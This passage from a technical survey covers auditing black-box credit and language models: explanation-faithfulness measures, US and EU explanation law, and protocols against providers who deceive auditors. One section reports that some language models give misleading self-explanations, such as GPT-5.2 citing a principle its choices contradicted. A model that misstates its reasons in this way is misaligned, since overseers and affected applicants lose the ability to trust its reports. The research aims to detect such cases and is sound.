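When the tester removes only one problem at a time, the explanation that names neither problem gets the best infidelity score. Removing either one alone changes nothing, which is what that explanation predicts. If the tester also removes both together, the explanation that names both ranks best, with an infidelity of 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.33 for naming debts alone or naming neither. The ranking therefore depends on which changes the tester tries, as well as on the formula.

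If the model instead rejected only people who had both problems, the scores for an explanation that named only her debts would reverse. Removing her debts would get her approved, so comprehensiveness would be 1, the best value. Keeping only her debts would also get her approved, so sufficiency would be 1, the worst value.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four features, a score of 20 and three explanations, each of which is best on one measure. Removing feature 3 alone lowers the score by 2, and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, so the explanation with the lowest infidelity gives them little importance. But removing both lowers the score by 19, so the explanation that names these two features is best on comprehensiveness.

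### What each measure leaves to the tester

Shanklin and colleagues propose a common form for such measures. Each measure specifies which altered inputs the tester compares with the original, how to judge the model's response to each comparison, and how to combine the judgments into one number. Comprehensiveness, for example, uses a single comparison, so it has nothing to combine, and it counts a large fall in the model's score as favourable. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

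They conclude that the measures disagree because "faithful" is incompletely specified, not because some measures are bad approximations of others. A list of features can mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Both readings are about the model's behaviour, and one can choose between them only by considering what the explanation will be used for. The loan example supports this, since each score in the table is a correct answer to a different question.

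Shanklin and colleagues are less convincing when they say that all eight measures share a single standard of accuracy, the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. Their common form only admits measures that use those scores, and they leave out tests that retrain the model without the named features. The measures therefore share this standard partly because of how Shanklin and colleagues selected them.

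If several measures are legitimate, a provider can calculate all of them and report only the most favorable result. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the measure, the reference values and the set of changes before the provider submits anything.

### A bank's method for choosing reasons

Shanklin and colleagues apply their account to adverse action notices, the letters in which US lenders state their principal reasons for rejecting an applicant. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose these reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method groups related features into factors an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant's score with the score of a reference profile that the lender would approve, and uses the Shapley calculation behind SHAP to give each factor a share of the difference. The notice names the factors that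 contribute most to the difference.

The reference profile affects which reasons rank highest. Wells Fargo's illustration used a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the lender rejected the applicant. Compared with an excellent applicant, she may fall furthest short on a feature she didn't need to improve to be approved. The bank's method allows either profile.

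Deciding what to do is harder when factors interact. In one of their examples, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's score (in log-odds, where higher means riskier), but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, so the four contributions are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, and a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If her credit use was misreported, nothing in the notice would prompt her to check it.

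Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but break another. If the penalty of 4 applied when *either* factor was adverse, and both were, changing one would not remove the penalty, so this ranking would credit neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to rank the factors.

The Shapley contributions are 2 and 2 in both cases, so they don't show whether she could remove the penalty with one change or would need two. An auditor could judge the list as a whole by how much the score falls when all the named factors change together. When the penalty needs both factors, the best pair of reasons is missed payments plus either half of the interaction, which lowers the score by 7, compared with 5.5 for the bank's choice of missed payments and inquiries. When either factor triggers the penalty, the bank's choice is the best pair. This test applies comprehensiveness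 to the whole notice, and it suits a reader who wants to know what to change. It still doesn't determine which half of an interacting pair to name, so the applicant might not hear about the misreported entry.

### What the law requires of stated reasons

US law requires lenders to give their actual reasons for refusing credit. Congress added the duty to state reasons to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, partly on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with a credit-scoring system may list only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any principal reason. If the lender's model used postcode, a letter that gives income as the reason breaks these rules,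 even if a decision tree based on income matches every one of the model's decisions.

The rules don't require a lender to use any particular method to select the reasons it lists, or to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. As two examples, the interpretation says a lender can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or for people at or just above the passing score.

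The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, said in a 2022 circular that the duty applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. It issued another circular on these notices in 2023 and withdrew both in 2025, along with other guidance. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, the statute and the official interpretation did not change, so lenders that use complex models still have to give accurate reasons.

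In April 2026 the bureau published a final rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effect on a group, even without intent to discriminate. The rule keeps the notice requirements and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Auditors applying this regulation can therefore rely less on a 20-point parity gap alone and have more need for evidence of what the model's decisions depend on.

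In Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. A complex formula is not enough, because she could not understand it. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

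An explanation of how the result would have changed if the input had been different is closer to comprehensiveness than to sufficiency. It also has to come from the real model, because a surrogate may point to the wrong feature to change.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly and adversely affect someone and are based on the system's output, for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring. The affected person can request the explanation from whoever used the system, unless other EU law already provides the same right.

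Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The proposed delay covers the provisions that define high-risk systems but not Article 86, so a lender could argue that the right has no effect until the definition applies. An auditor should check the current consolidated text before relying on Article 86.

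### Open language models as stand-ins for closed ones

When the black box is a commercial language model, researchers often study an open model instead and assume the closed one works similarly. Chlenski and colleagues tested this assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The open models were not trained to imitate the closed ones, so they are surrogates in a looser sense than the lender's tree.

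The main test used passages followed by a yes-or-no question. For each model, the researchers removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much the model's preference for one answer over the other changed. This change is the sentence's attribution. They then measured how well one model's results predicted another's, using the squared correlation r². For the typical pair of models, r² was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the attributions. When they removed single words instead, r² for the attributions fell to 0.17, while r² for the answers did not change. Across all tests, the answers matched more closely between models than the attributions did in 360 of 385 comparisons.

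Similar internal workings didn't guarantee similar attributions. Among the open models, attention patterns, which describe how much weight a model gives each part of the text, agreed closely (r² = 0.90). But one model's attention patterns were almost useless for predicting which sentences affected another model's answer (r² = 0.002). Removing a sentence also caused internal changes of similar size across models (0.84), but their direction relative to the answer was not similar (0.20). An auditor who finds that two models give weight to the same words therefore has little evidence that the same words drive their answers.

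Part of the difference between answers and attributions comes from pooling "true" and "false" questions, which inflates agreement on the answers. Among questions whose correct answer was "true", r² was 0.50 for the answers and 0.43 for the attributions, and among the "false" ones the two were about equal. When both models were right, they agreed more about the attributions than about the answers, so models don't always agree more on answers than on reasons. But within each class, r² for the attributions was only about 0.43, which is low for using one model's reasons as evidence about another's.

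An open model is a better stand-in for a closed one on some inputs than on others. Qwen 2.5-14B identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time in the one-third of cases where a single sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, and 47% of the time in the rest. Choosing a sentence by word overlap succeeded in 63% of the cases with strong support. An auditor can calculate the strength of support from the open model alone, and so can tell where the stand-in is more trustworthy. Checking the stand-in against the closed model requires the closed model's answer probabilities, which are not available for the Claude and GPT-5 families.

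### Models' explanations of themselves

An auditor can also ask a language model to explain its own answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short descriptions of real cases, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and asked for a decision and an explanation. Other language models then predicted the first model's decision on a similar case from the same dataset, with at most two features changed. They did this with and without the explanation. The measure is

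normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11% to 37%.

Explanations written by other models helped nearly as much as the model's own. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, and the gain fell by 2 to 4 points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. The difference was consistent across families, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about its decisions that other models' explanations lack. But most of the gain came from information that another capable model could infer from the case and the answer.

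An explanation can also score well on this test by giving a wrong reason that correlates with the right one. The similar cases come from real data, so they have the same correlations as that data. If a lender's language model based its decisions on postcode but gave income as the reason, the explanation would still help observers predict its decisions wherever postcode and income were correlated. A high gain is therefore good evidence that an explanation helps predict decisions about real people, but weaker evidence that it names the actual cause.

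Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all the observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. If it had followed its stated principle, it would have stayed on course again, so its choice evidently depended on sex. Misleading explanations were not generally more common when protected characteristics changed. In the income-prediction task, they were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did.

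Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no obvious incentive to hide their reasons, and they say that models with such an incentive could behave differently. A lender's model might have one if its developers had trained it to give reasons that customers accept. An auditor can still use its explanations as leads. If an explanation cites an applicant's income as the reason for her rejection, the auditor can raise the income, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the decision changes.

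## Checking the explanation against the deployed model

An auditor can raise an applicant's income and check whether the decision changes, but this relies on the lender to run its real model and report the result. If the lender wants to hide something, either the explanation or the reported decisions may be false. The auditor's ability to check them depends on which one is trustworthy and whether the auditor can choose the inputs.

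### Local explanations checked against decisions

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many records a random group of applicants would need to pool to tell whether their local explanations describe the model. Each record contains an applicant's details, the decision and the explanation.

They treat a local explanation for an applicant x as a region R around x and a simple rule g that should match the model f inside R. An example is "among applicants who earn $30,000 to $40,000 and have debts above 40% of income, the lender rejects everyone". They then define three quantities:

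- The local loss at x is the share of people in R for whom g and f give different decisions.
- The explainability loss is the share of all applicants whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ, a limit the auditor chooses.
- The local mass is the share of the population that falls inside R. The locality λ of an explanation method is the smallest local mass of any of its explanations.

If the region in the example contains 200 of the 10,000 applicants, its local mass is 2%. If the rule is wrong about 30 of those 200, the local loss is 15%, and the explanation fails at γ = 10%. If 1,200 of the 10,000 explanations fail, the explainability loss is 12%.

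An applicant's own record can't expose a false explanation, because the provider can always find a rule that fits one decision. The group needs records from other people in the same region, and to get 100 of them from a region with a mass of 2%, it needs about 5,000 records. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no clever method avoids this in general. For any method the auditor uses, there are a model and an explanation method with locality λ for which the estimated explainability loss is wrong at least a third of the time, if the number of records is below

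c / (ε × λ^(1 − kε)).

Here c and k are constants, and ε is the larger of two tolerances: ε₁, the relative error the auditor accepts in γ, and ε₂, the error the auditor accepts in the explainability loss. They also describe a method that succeeds with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

records, ignoring logarithmic factors. For small tolerances, both numbers grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so halving the size of the regions doubles the data needed. An auditor might hope to combine many regions that contain only two or three records each. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg rule this out by constructing models for which so few records per region carry no information about the loss.

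### How rarely two applicants share a region

Regions can be extremely small when a model uses many features. In an artificial example, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg place the population on three concentric spheres, and the model gives people on the middle sphere one decision and everyone else the opposite decision. If the explanation for a person on the outer sphere uses a linear rule inside a ball, either the rule is wrong about at least a sixth of the people in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features.

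| Features | Largest share of the population in the region | Other people expected in it, out of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 123 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion | 0.000009 |

If all 10,000 applicants had regions as small as the last one, the chance that any region contained a second applicant would be under 9%. Even if the applicants pooled all their records, they probably couldn't test a single explanation.

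Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that in high dimensions, decisions and explanations alone are often not enough to establish trust, and that only a third party with more access to the model can do so. The spheres are an extreme case, though, and for real data they argue from published examples of image explanations and don't measure local mass. They accept that Anchors, a method whose regions are boxes in which the model gives nearly everyone the same decision, can be auditable on tables with few features. Such an audit may therefore be feasible for a lender with a dozen inputs, but probably isn't for one with 518 variables, as in the credit-bureau study.

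Their definitions also leave out SHAP, because a list of contributions specifies neither a region nor a rule. A low explainability loss is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can match the model throughout its region and still mislead its reader.

The auditor in these theorems sees a random sample of people and can't choose inputs. An auditor with query access can instead generate 300 variations on one applicant inside her region and compare the rule's answers with the model's. If they agree on all 300, the local loss is probably below 1%, however small the region is. The variations have to resemble real people, and the lender has to answer honestly. Checking 200 applicants this way would take 60,000 queries.

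### Explanations the auditor can trust

*XAudit* covers the opposite case, in which the provider tells the truth and the auditor uses explanations to reduce the number of queries. Yadav and colleagues studied how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature such as postcode. With counterfactuals and a linear model, one query is enough. Other kinds of explanation help less reliably.

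A true anchor can be useless to an auditor if its box extends only away from the decision boundary, because it then adds no information about where the boundary is. In the worst case, an auditor of a linear model with d features therefore needs about as many queries as without explanations, a number proportional to d × log(1/ε), where ε is the required accuracy. Typical anchors helped more on the Adult income data, where the auditor learned the model's weights more accurately than without anchors and used fewer than half the queries. The researchers generated those anchors themselves as boxes of a fixed size, so a provider's anchors might reduce the number of queries by more or less.

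If the model is a decision tree, the provider can explain each decision by giving the path through the tree. The auditor then changes one value on the path to reach a new branch, and repeats this until the feature of interest appears. In the worst case this takes about as many queries as the tree has nodes, but on average it took far fewer.

| Data and feature | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random pairs |
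| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, sex | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult, sex | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, sex | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

All of these trees used the feature, so the averages measure how quickly an auditor finds a feature that is present. To establish that a tree never uses postcode, the auditor has to explore every branch, which is close to the worst case.

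### False explanations with true decisions

A provider may have to report its decisions truthfully because applicants already have letters recording them, but it can still lie in its explanations. Yadav and colleagues consider how an auditor could verify each kind of explanation.

To check an anchor, the auditor samples inputs from its box and counts how many get the stated decision. The number of samples needed grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the error the auditor will tolerate. By the inequality the researchers use, checking one anchor to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence could take about 740 queries. If changing the postcode alters the decision in 5% of cases, testing about 60 random pairs of inputs that differ only in postcode, or 120 queries, would reveal this with the same confidence. The researchers conclude that an auditor who expects lies should skip the anchors and test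 pairs.

A counterfactual contains two claims: that the profile gets the opposite decision, and that no closer profile does. The auditor can check the first with one query. The second is much harder to confirm, and for some kinds of model it is computationally intractable. The auditor can try to disprove it by sampling closer profiles and looking for one with the opposite decision, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. This uncertainty undermines the single-query audit, because the auditor's conclusion about postcode depends on having the closest profile.

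If the provider answers every query with a model other than the deployed one, the labels and explanations can be perfectly consistent with each other, and the auditor cannot detect the substitution. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the provider give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries.

### Comparing the answers with what the auditor knows

Providers sometimes treat auditors differently from other users. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements and removed the advertisements those searches would find. The auditor therefore needs some independent way to check the provider's answers.

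*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the provider's answers with a labelled dataset that the auditor has collected. The auditor rejects the answers as dishonest if they disagree with the true labels more often than a plausible model would. The method assumes that an honest provider's model would pass this test and that at least one fair model would too.

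The dataset also has to be private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider who knows exactly what the auditor will accept can always supply answers that look both fair and honest. Even a private dataset doesn't help if its labels show no gap between groups, because altering answers to look fair then brings them closer to what the auditor expects.

Tests of the method used predictions of employment from US census data and photographs of celebrities, with between 100 and 5,000 audit queries. When the task was to recognise a smile, the gap that a provider could conceal fell to zero as the number of queries grew. In the other three tests, the provider could still conceal part of the gap, even with thousands of queries. Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models make similar predictions and the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. Loan repayment is much harder to predict, so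 I expect altered answers about loans to pass as ordinary mistakes.

The auditor would also lack true labels for rejected applicants, as the lender does.

The limit is also hard to set. In these tests, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues set it at the error rate of the best model they could train, so an honest lender with a slightly worse model would fail.

### Hiding which answers the auditor will use

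*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* describes a protocol in which the provider doesn't learn which inputs the audit uses. The provider and auditor agree on a large set of candidate inputs, and the provider records the model's answer to each one and commits to those answers. The auditor then retrieves a random subset through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets someone read entries from a database without revealing which ones. Some of the retrieved inputs are "canaries", for which the auditor already knows the model's real answer.

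The method takes little compute. Each retrieval took about a millisecond from a 128-kilobyte database and under four seconds from an 8-gigabyte one. The lender's 10,000 yes-or-no decisions would fit in less than 2 kilobytes.

The researchers calculated how often 50 canaries would expose a provider that wanted to hide half of its parity gap. They assumed that each canary had an 80% chance of going unrecognised.

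| Data and groups | Answers altered, ordinary audit | Answers altered, hidden audit | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS, race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit-card default, sex | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement depends on how cautious the provider is. The numbers for the hidden audit are for a provider that removes the whole gap from the candidate set, to be confident that a random subset will show no more than half of it. A provider could pass with fewer changes. A rough calculation for the COMPAS example suggests that about 95 changes would give an 80% chance of passing, and detection would then be about 75%. The protocol also requires the provider's cooperation and a candidate set that represents the people the model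 serves.

Which decision letters an auditor checks may matter more than how many. Suppose a lender hides a gap in approval rates by reporting 400 of its 1,400 rejections in group B as approvals. Fifty letters from random applicants would have an 87% chance of exposing this, and ten letters from rejected members of B would have a 97% chance. The check works only if the lender doesn't know who has shared a letter, so people who have already complained are a poor choice.

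### What a company can change after passing

A provider might answer honestly during the audit and then deploy a different model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much larger the parity gap could become if the new model only had to repeat the answers the auditor had seen. They prove that the company can always increase the gap by at least

(N − B) / s,

where B is the number of decisions the auditor checks, s is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if the company reversed them.

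The lender rejects 4,000 people in A and approves 600 in B, so N is 4,600. If the auditor checks 1,000 decisions, the lender can still widen the gap by 3,600/8,000, or 45 percentage points, even if the auditor picks the best 1,000 to check. The bound reaches zero only when the auditor checks all 4,600.

This result assumes that the company can deploy any model and is trying to make the gap as large as possible, which few lenders would want. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to logistic regressions and small neural networks, the increases were consistently below the bound. For logistic regression on COMPAS data, very little increase was possible once the auditor had checked about 50 people. The bound is a reason to repeat audits with new inputs after deployment, but it doesn't estimate what a typical lender would do.

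### Several auditors, some of them dishonest

Consumer groups or regulators may need to combine their results to get enough data on each group of people. They can share counts of decisions without sharing anyone's details, but a participant who works for the provider can invent counts. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 honest auditors of a language model that labelled comments as toxic. The true gap between comments about two religions was 23 points, and two dishonest auditors were enough to make the model look fair.

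To counter dishonest auditors, Biswas and colleagues propose auditing in rounds, with each auditor making a fixed number of queries per round. Every auditor gives less weight to colleagues whose new counts are inconsistent with their own earlier ones. This reduced the error in the estimated gap by up to 78% on average, and no moderately or very unfair model passed even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the limit were harder to judge correctly. Biswas and colleagues assume that dishonest auditors don't coordinate and that the provider can't distinguish audit queries from ordinary use, so the method doesn't protect against a provider that alters its answers to auditors.

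### Proofs that an explanation came from a committed model

Cryptography can tie an explanation to a particular model without revealing the model. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that discloses nothing about the model and prevents the provider from later substituting a different one. With each explanation, the provider then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the recipient that a statement about the hidden model is true and reveals nothing else.

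Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built such a system for LIME. An applicant submits her details and receives a decision, an explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model. The proof covers each step of LIME:

- The provider commits to a secret random number, the applicant supplies another, and the two together determine which variations LIME generates. The provider therefore can't rerun LIME until it gets a convenient explanation.
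- The proof confirms the model's answer to every variation.
- The proof confirms that the final regression is close to the best possible fit, which is cheaper than repeating the calculation inside the proof.

With 300 variations and a small neural network, generating a proof took about 70 seconds on a server with 64 processors. The proof was about 10 kilobytes, and the applicant could check it in 0.11 seconds. A variant that explains the nearest point on the decision boundary took nearly five minutes. At 70 seconds each, the lender could prove explanations for all 5,400 rejected applicants in about four and a half days on one machine.

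The networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. Proofs for larger models take much longer. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that zkGPT, a system for proving a language model's outputs, took 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token response that the model generated in under a tenth of a second. If each of LIME's 300 variations took that long to prove, one explanation would take about 12 hours. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates methods for governing AI systems, classes such proofs as still needing research and finds that none of the four vendors it examined offers them.

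### What the proofs leave open

A valid proof shows that the provider ran LIME correctly, but LIME can still give a poor explanation, such as one that omits postcode because of a cap on the number of features. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a provider could train a model to make biased decisions while producing harmless-looking explanations. ExpProof would certify those explanations as correct.

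Proofs about training could address part of this problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, in which the provider proves that it trained a committed model on committed data, and auditors can later request further checks on both. In Confidential-PROFITT, the provider proves that it trained a decision tree under fairness constraints. *ZK-Value* (2026) applies similar techniques to Shapley scores, but these measure the value of training examples rather than the influence of an applicant's features.

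An auditor who mainly wants the parity gap can ask for a proof of the gap instead. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) did this for 32,768 US mortgage applications, divided into 32 batches, and each proof took under four seconds. The combined gap was within 0.3 points of the true value for the full test data. The paper demonstrated the method on only one class of model, and the software couldn't yet handle gradient-boosted trees, which many lenders might prefer. Some of the safeguards against a bank selecting favourable records exist only as designs.

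Such a certificate may hold only for the data in the audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider who knows the audit data in advance can obtain a valid certificate for a model that behaves very differently on other data. In one test, a model certified as over 99% accurate was right less than 30% of the time on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes reviewed in the paper were at least partly vulnerable. To prevent this, the auditor should draw fresh audit data only after the provider has committed to its model, and shouldn't reuse the data once the provider has seen them.

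Secure hardware is a faster alternative. The provider runs the audit inside a protected part of a processor, which issues a signed statement identifying the model and the test it ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) favours this approach for large language models because proofs still require too much computation. Uddin and colleagues note that it runs at nearly normal speed, but that the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in such hardware. Like a proof, secure hardware can confirm that a test was run correctly, but not that the test was a good one.

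### What access to the model would settle

Many of these difficulties disappear if the auditor, or a third party both sides trust, can run a copy of the model. Uddin and colleagues report that US banks already give examiners model weights and validation data fairly often. With a copy, the auditor can test any number of variations inside an applicant's region, run LIME or SHAP with settings the provider didn't choose, and change postcodes without the provider knowing. The provider also can't alter individual answers.

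The auditor still has to confirm that the copy is the deployed model. A commitment can establish this if each decision comes with a proof, and decision letters can provide a statistical check. If the copy reproduces every decision in letters from 300 random applicants in A and 300 in B, it probably disagrees with the deployed model on no more than 1% of either group, so the two models' parity gaps differ by at most about 2 points. The letters have to be recent, because the lender may update its model.

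Most of this benefit comes from running the model privately, and much less comes from reading its weights. Goyal and colleagues found that seeing a classifier's internals barely improved estimates of its parity gap. Internals are more useful for ruling things out. No practical number of queries can prove that a large model never uses postcode, but the auditor can see from the code whether postcode is an input. The model could still infer roughly where someone lives from other inputs, and the auditor would need the training data to find out how well.

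An auditor with access to the training code and records could also find out whether the provider trained the model to produce harmless-looking explanations, which ExpProof can't detect. A provider that falsifies explanations could falsify its records too, so the auditor would have to retrain the model and compare the result with the deployed one.
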